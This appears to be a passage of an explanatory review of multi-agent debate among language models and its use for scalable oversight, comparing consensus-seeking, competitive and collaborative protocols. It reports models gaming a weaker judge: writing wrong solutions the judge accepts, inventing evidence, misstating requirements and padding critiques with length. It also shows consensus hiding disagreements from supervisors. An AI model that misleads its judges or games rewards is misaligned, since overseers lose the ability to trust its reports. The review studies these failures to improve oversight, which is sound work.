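Wynn's group then tried to stop agents from agreeing for the sake of it. Political scientists have found that people's answers to factual questions show less partisan bias when correct answers earn money, so the group told the models that they would receive a fixed payoff for each right answer and should maximize their total. This didn't significantly reduce the number of changes from right to wrong answers, and in many cases the number rose.

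The payoff is only words in a prompt, so the experiment only loosely resembles paying people. The result also makes sense if the agents treat their peers' answers as evidence. An agent persuaded of a wrong answer would then rate it as the most likely one, so a reward for being right would give it no reason to switch back.

### Variety from a single model

If debate depends on having different answers, a single model might be able to supply them. Zhu and colleagues, who trained copies of small models to state their confidence, first tried raising the temperature. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.2 barely changed the number of distinct answers Qwen gave in five samples (1.42 against 1.45) and lowered its accuracy by 2 points. The copies varied their reasoning, sometimes writing it in Chinese or Korean, but reached the same answers.

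The second method, sampling ten answers and keeping the five most varied, did better. The share of panels with at least one right initial answer rose from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama. Most of this increase must come from drawing ten samples instead of five, because the selection keeps every distinct answer unless there are more than five. Qwen's increase is surprisingly large, because its panels gained only 0.16 distinct answers per question on average. Nearly three quarters of the added answers would have to be right, even though the model rarely gave them.

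Selecting for variety gives minority answers more weight. If nine of ten samples agree and one differs, the panel of five includes the one that differs, so its share rises from 10% to 20%. When the model is usually right, this mostly adds wrong answers to the discussion, which may be why the method trailed a plain vote on the full MMLU. Without selection, the number of distinct initial answers hardly predicted how much a debate would gain. Over 26,624 questions, the correlation was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, so variety accounted for at most half a percent of the variance in gains.

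The evidence for stated confidence is somewhat better. Zhu and colleagues trained one set of copies only to choose the best answer after reading the others, and another set to report accurate confidence as well. Both sets started from the varied answers. The set trained on confidence scored higher in 15 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama.

During training, the copies began to skip the discussion and write only a final answer. The researchers then rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced" half as much as a right answer. This reward makes the replies read like a discussion, but a copy can earn it without using anything its peers wrote. The fact that the copies skipped the discussion also suggests that they gained little from engaging with one another's reasoning when they were rewarded mainly for being right.

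## Consensus, competition and shared truth-seeking compared

Researchers mix models so that a panel will disagree more, but most cooperative debates are meant to end in agreement. The judge in the 2018 proposal needs the debaters to disagree in order to decide. What a panel loses by seeking agreement therefore depends on who will use the result.

### What the 2018 design relied on

Irving and colleagues compare a debate to a game of Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's opening move is good, because that depends on every way the game could continue. But if two strong players play on from that move to the end, the novice can count the score, and the result is evidence about the move.

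This works because each player looks for the best reply to every move and wins only if the other loses. The scorer isn't a player and can see the whole board. Debate likewise has an opponent for each claim, a reward for exposing errors, a judge who isn't a debater, and a record the judge can use. Debaters may reveal parts of something too big for a person to read, such as a long document, but only if they can't fake those parts. Irving's group notes that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

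Consensus-seeking debate lacks most features of competitive debate. Du et al.'s GSM8K prompt doesn't ask any copy of the model to find fault, and the copies aren't trained on the outcome, so none gains anything by exposing a mistake. The final answer comes from a vote over the copies' last answers, not from a judge who reads the exchange. Some later designs restore the judge.

The debaters in the 2018 game can also be copies of one model, trained by self-play, and neither can point out a flaw that the model can't detect. But if Bob notices a mistake by Alice, he is rewarded for pointing it out, whereas a cooperating copy that notices the same mistake gains nothing by objecting and may simply agree.

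### Agreement as evidence

Suppose a supervisor gives two copies of a model 100 yes-or-no questions. They agree on 80, and 60 of those answers are right. They disagree on the other 20, and each copy is right on half of those, so each scores 70. The supervisor can't tell which of the agreed answers are wrong, but she can see which 20 questions the copies disagree on and spend her time on those. If she settles them all correctly, she ends up with 80 right answers.

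If the copies then discuss the questions until they agree, and settle 12 of the 20 disputes correctly, the panel's total rises from 70 right answers to 72. But the supervisor is worse off, because she now has 100 agreed answers, 28 of them wrong, and no sign of which ones were in dispute.

When copies of a real model disagree, their answers are less likely to be right. In Hao's experiment with five copies of GPT-4o, the initial answers were right about 85% of the time when all five matched and 37% when they didn't. A supervisor who sees only the panel's answers after a long discussion can't tell which questions the copies initially disagreed on.

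An opponent told to attack the agreed answers might also find some of the 20 mistakes that the copies in the example shared from the start.

### Judges between opposing debaters

Two studies from 2024 tested whether an opponent helps a judge who knows less than the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two debaters argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The judge couldn't read the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text.

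After a debate, human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time, and language model judges did so 76% of the time. With only the question and the two answers, humans scored 60% and models 48%. In a control, a single model argued for one of the answers, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions. Human judges then scored 78% and models 54%.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win. This made the judge more accurate, because debaters arguing for the right answer improved more than those arguing for the wrong one. But making a lone adviser more persuasive made the judge less accurate. These results support the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they depend on the verified quotations. Khan's group points out that without them, a debater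 could invent a different story and the judge would have no way of knowing.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the test to nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, including mathematics, logic and science questions on which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat the lone adviser on all nine. Debate also beat a judge working alone when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't read, but it gave little or no advantage on most other tasks. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, it did worse on those other tasks with a debate than without one.

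Kenton's group also tested models arguing for answers they had chosen themselves, which is closer to how people would use such a system. When the model argued alone, the judge was as easily convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. Adding an opponent helped the judge catch many more of the wrong choices, but the judge also rejected more of the right ones.

Neither study trained the debaters, although the 2018 game was meant for training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train them in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A Google model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, rewarded only by a weaker model's judgment of its solutions. As training went on, it got better at writing wrong solutions that the weaker model accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

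In the debate version, another copy earned a reward for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%. Both accuracy and the judge's ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones held up for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half the gap.

In early trials without a word limit, however, the opponent wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every case, because the judge favored long answers. The researchers think players trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something limits them. They settled on limits of up to 150 words, which also stopped the opponent from making some complicated points clearly.

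### Three ways of looking for mistakes

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) ran competitive debates, consensus-seeking debates and a third kind of their own on the same task. (A different Chen's panel combined ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2.) The figures here come from the revised version of the paper, which was first posted in October 2025.

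The debaters had to decide whether a GPT-4 response contained a mistake. The test, ReaLMistake, has 140 responses for each of three tasks: writing a mathematics problem that meets a list of requirements, checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a factual question has an answer. About 62% of the responses contain a mistake.

Before running any debates, Chen's group calculated how much two models could gain from a perfect combination, which gives the right answer whenever either model does. It would remove between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors, depending on the pair and the task. This estimate is generous because it counts lucky guesses. If two people each answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, each would be wrong half the time and both would be wrong a quarter of the time, so a perfect combination would remove 50% of each person's errors.

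The competitive debates followed Kenton's 2024 design, in which one debater argued that the response contained a mistake, another argued that it didn't, and a judge decided. The consensus-seeking debates used Du's method.

The group calls its protocol collaborative, but the prompt still assigns the debaters opposite answers and leaves the verdict to a judge. The debaters' stated aim differs from that of the competitive debaters. Each debater must propose two to four checks that would settle the question and apply them to both sides. Each must also quote the requirements it relies on, accept its opponent's valid points, name a possible flaw in its own argument and state its confidence. A program verifies the quotations. The models debate only if their initial answers differ, whereas the competitive debaters argue about every response.

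The table gives each protocol's average F2 score, which is explained below. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

| Debaters | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
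| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Two of the six pairs are the same models with a different judge. The collaborative protocol scored highest of the three for every pair and beat the better single model for four of them. Consensus-seeking debate beat the better single model only when it paired GPT-4o-mini with Llama, which are about equally good at this task, and competitive debate never did. Liang's protocol, which Chen and colleagues also tested, averaged about 53, as low as competitive debate.

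When both debaters were copies of GPT-4o-mini, the collaborative protocol scored 80.9, slightly below one copy alone. Chen's group concludes that the protocol's gains depend on the debaters being different models.

### A score that rewards suspicion

F2 combines precision, P, the share of flagged responses that really contain a mistake, with recall, R, the share of mistaken responses that the panel flags:

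F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The formula gives recall much more weight because missing a mistake is considered worse than a false alarm. But when 62% of the responses are mistaken, a program that flags every response without reading it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.62, and scores about 89. That is higher than any average in the table and close to the human annotators' average of 89.4.

A panel can raise its score just by flagging more responses as mistaken. The published scores imply that when GPT-4o-mini and Llama checked mathematics problems collaboratively, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, they found all 87 mistaken responses but also flagged 48 of the 53 correct ones. On a measure that weights precision and recall equally, flagging every response scores 76.8, and the collaborative protocol beat that with only one of the six pairs.

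Chen's group repeated the test ten times with four of the pairs. The collaborative protocol beat consensus-seeking debate by 0.6 to 2.6 points, and the differences were statistically significant. But every run used the same 420 responses, so the results show that the ranking would hold if the models were rerun, not that it would hold for new responses. A panel can easily raise its F2 by being more suspicious, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that the collaborative panel understood the responses better.

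The evidence that competition fails is stronger. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own debates with DeepSeek-R1 about whether questions had answers, the scores imply that it sided with the debater defending the response 120 times out of 140 and found only 10 of the 87 mistakes. Its accuracy was about 38%, worse than random guessing, and most of its errors came from accepting flawed responses. The result depended heavily on the judge, since competitive debate between the same two models scored 80.2 with Llama judging and 56.4 with GPT-4o-mini.

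### Invented evidence and echoes

In the transcripts of the competitive debates, debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims. They would misstate a requirement of the task, or call a response "fundamentally flawed", to win over the judge. In the consensus-seeking debates, debaters commonly produced near copies of each other's arguments instead of checking the response for themselves. Invented evidence, overconfidence and repetition were all rarer in the collaborative debates, though some overconfidence remained.

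Chen's group also had an independent rater check the claims that debaters made when their initial answers differed. The collaborative debates had the largest share of claims the rater found to be supported, and the competitive debates had the largest share it found to be false. The consensus-seeking debates settled disagreements largely without regard to which side was right, so the correct side prevailed at a rate close to chance.

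A debater may repeat an argument because it has checked the point and found it correct, so repetition isn't always a bad sign. The rater's results are stronger evidence than repetition because they concern whether the claims were true.

### Three propositions about goals

Chen and colleagues trace these faults to the goals that each protocol gives the debaters, and they support the argument with game theory. Let Y be the right answer, X what the judge knows from the two models' initial answers and reasoning, and M the debate messages. R(X) is the lowest possible error rate when predicting Y from X alone, and R(X, M) is the lowest when predicting it from both X and M. R(X, M) can't be higher than R(X), because an ideal judge can ignore unhelpful messages.

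In the competitive game, a debater's payoff is the chance that the judge picks its side. The group treats the messages as what economists call cheap talk, meaning that they cost nothing to send. Such games have a "babbling" equilibrium. If the judge ignores the messages, a debater gains nothing by making them informative, and if the messages are uninformative, the judge is right to ignore them. No player can do better by changing its behavior alone. With V for the judge's error rate, the proposition is

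V(competitive) = R(X)

So the wish to win doesn't by itself guarantee that the judge learns anything.

In the consensus game, both debaters' payoff is the chance that they agree. Chen's group models this as a filter that passes on only S, the part of the messages that both debaters accept:

R(X, S) ≥ R(X, M)

A judge can't reach a better verdict by seeing less of what the debaters found. Suppose one debater finds that a response breaks a requirement but drops the objection to reach agreement. If the objection would have changed the verdict, the judge makes a mistake that hearing it would have prevented.

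In the collaborative game, a debater's payoff is the amount of information its messages add about Y. The judge can always ignore the messages, so the error rate is at most R(X), and the group argues that it is lower whenever the messages carry information. Together, the propositions give a ranking:

V(collaborative) ≤ V(consensus) ≤ V(competitive)

### What the ranking assumes

Part of this ranking comes from the definitions. A game can have several equilibria, and the group evaluates the three protocols at different ones. In each case the judge chooses the best available rule for reaching a verdict. The competitive protocol then gets the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, while the other two get the one that is best:

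V(competitive) = min over rules, max over equilibria, of P(judge is wrong)

V(consensus) and V(collaborative) = min over rules, min over equilibria, of P(judge is wrong)

If consensus were also evaluated at its worst equilibrium, its advantage over competition would vanish. Two debaters that both immediately say "no mistake", whatever the response, get the highest possible payoff but give the judge no new information, so the error rate is R(X). Competition's error rate could fall below R(X) if it were evaluated at its best equilibrium and that equilibrium were informative, but the propositions don't show where it would then rank. Chen and colleagues describe their competition result as a worst case and accept that the 2024 experiments by Khan's group and Kenton's group found informative competition.

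Whether competing debaters have to babble also depends on what the judge can check. If debaters can produce verified quotations and know that the judge will act on them, the one defending the truth has a reason to produce one, and babbling is no longer an equilibrium. Chen's proof assumes that the debaters' best strategies leave the messages unrelated to the right answer, as in the example of the coin that the judge never sees. The 2018 design tries to avoid this by letting the judge inspect the point on which the dispute depends.

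There are two smaller gaps. First, the proposition about consensus compares the same messages with and without the disagreements. Debaters with different goals would write different messages, so the proposition doesn't directly rank two protocols. Second, the argument for collaboration depends on information always reducing errors, but it doesn't always do so. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of an answer, and an informative message is equally likely to raise that to 95% or lower it to 85%. The judge gives the same verdict either way and is still wrong 10% of the time.

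The models in the experiments don't have these payoffs either. Chen's group prompted already trained models without rewarding them, so "win" and "seek the truth" are instructions that a model may follow loosely. When told to be hostile, the models in Qian's experiments conceded many points but kept their answers.

So the collaborative protocol may do better for reasons unrelated to the debaters' goals, such as having a list of specific checks to work through. The researchers tested some of these possibilities by removing the quotations, the stated confidence and the search for flaws from the prompt, which lowered the score only from 86.2 to 85.6. They take this as evidence that the collaborative aim matters most. But in their main results, Du's consensus-seeking method scored 85.5 with the same two models and the same judge, although the section on this test reports 75.4. If 85.5 is correct,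 the simplified collaborative prompt did only about as well as Du's method.

### Misled by opponents, or by agreement

The experiments can support a case against competition. A debater assigned a false position can win only by misleading the judge, and Chen's competitive debaters invented evidence to do so. Kenton's critic learned to win by writing longer arguments. A better judge would address both problems, but a supervisor of stronger systems may not have one.

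The effect of debate varies by judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known technologies. They arranged for about half the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the humans' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still only a little better than a coin toss, while questioning a lone adviser made no real difference. Among the language model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance.

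The case against cooperation is that it removes disagreement a judge could have used. Discussion among judges can also remove useful disagreement. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar judges discuss a verdict, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In panels of dissimilar judges, those in the minority gave up wrong answers more often. A supervisor who wants several opinions may therefore do better to collect them separately. Among the human panels, a weighted vote worked best.

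*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that a critic can be useful without being required to disagree. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic was free to agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The judge's score gave equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so the judge couldn't do well by rejecting everything.

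With three of the five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher when the critic opposed the proposer than when the proposer argued alone, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference with the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge tended to summarize its objection without checking it. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs, but it fits the experiments on story questions, where debate helped judges who could rely on verified quotations. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable gain.

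### Accuracy and oversight

When the aim is accuracy, a panel has to beat an equal number of independent answers. There is little evidence so far that the collaborative protocol does so, except in error detection. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with 16 model calls per problem. Collaborative debate scored 90.6%, consensus-seeking debate 87.8%, and Qwen alone, with the same number of calls, 90.8%. On a much harder set of 30 competition problems, collaborative debate solved 6, consensus-seeking debate 2, and Qwen alone 4. This result is promising for collaboration, but its lead over Qwen alone is only two problems.

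Oversight also requires the judge to recognize when not to trust the result. A panel could pass the accuracy test and fail this one, like the two copies that raised their score from 70 to 72 but hid their 20 disputes. Khan and colleagues measured this by asking human judges how confident they were. The judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. The supervisor could then look more closely at the rest.

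The two aims also call for different rewards. To train debaters on the collaborative payoff, a developer has to measure how much each message reveals about the right answer, and so has to know that answer. This is possible for school mathematics, but not for the tasks the 2018 proposal was meant for, where no one can supply the answer. Kenton and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that a developer who had correct labels could train on them directly. The competitive payoff needs only the judge's verdict, so it can be used when nobody knows the answer, but it also leaves the debaters free to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

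Some of what consensus-seeking debate loses is easy to restore. The program running the debate already has the initial answers, so it could show a supervisor which questions the copies disagreed on before they talked. That would recover most of the information in the example with 100 questions, with almost no extra computation. But it wouldn't prompt any copy to challenge an answer that they all share, and a supervisor who can't check the disputed answers would still need someone to argue each side.
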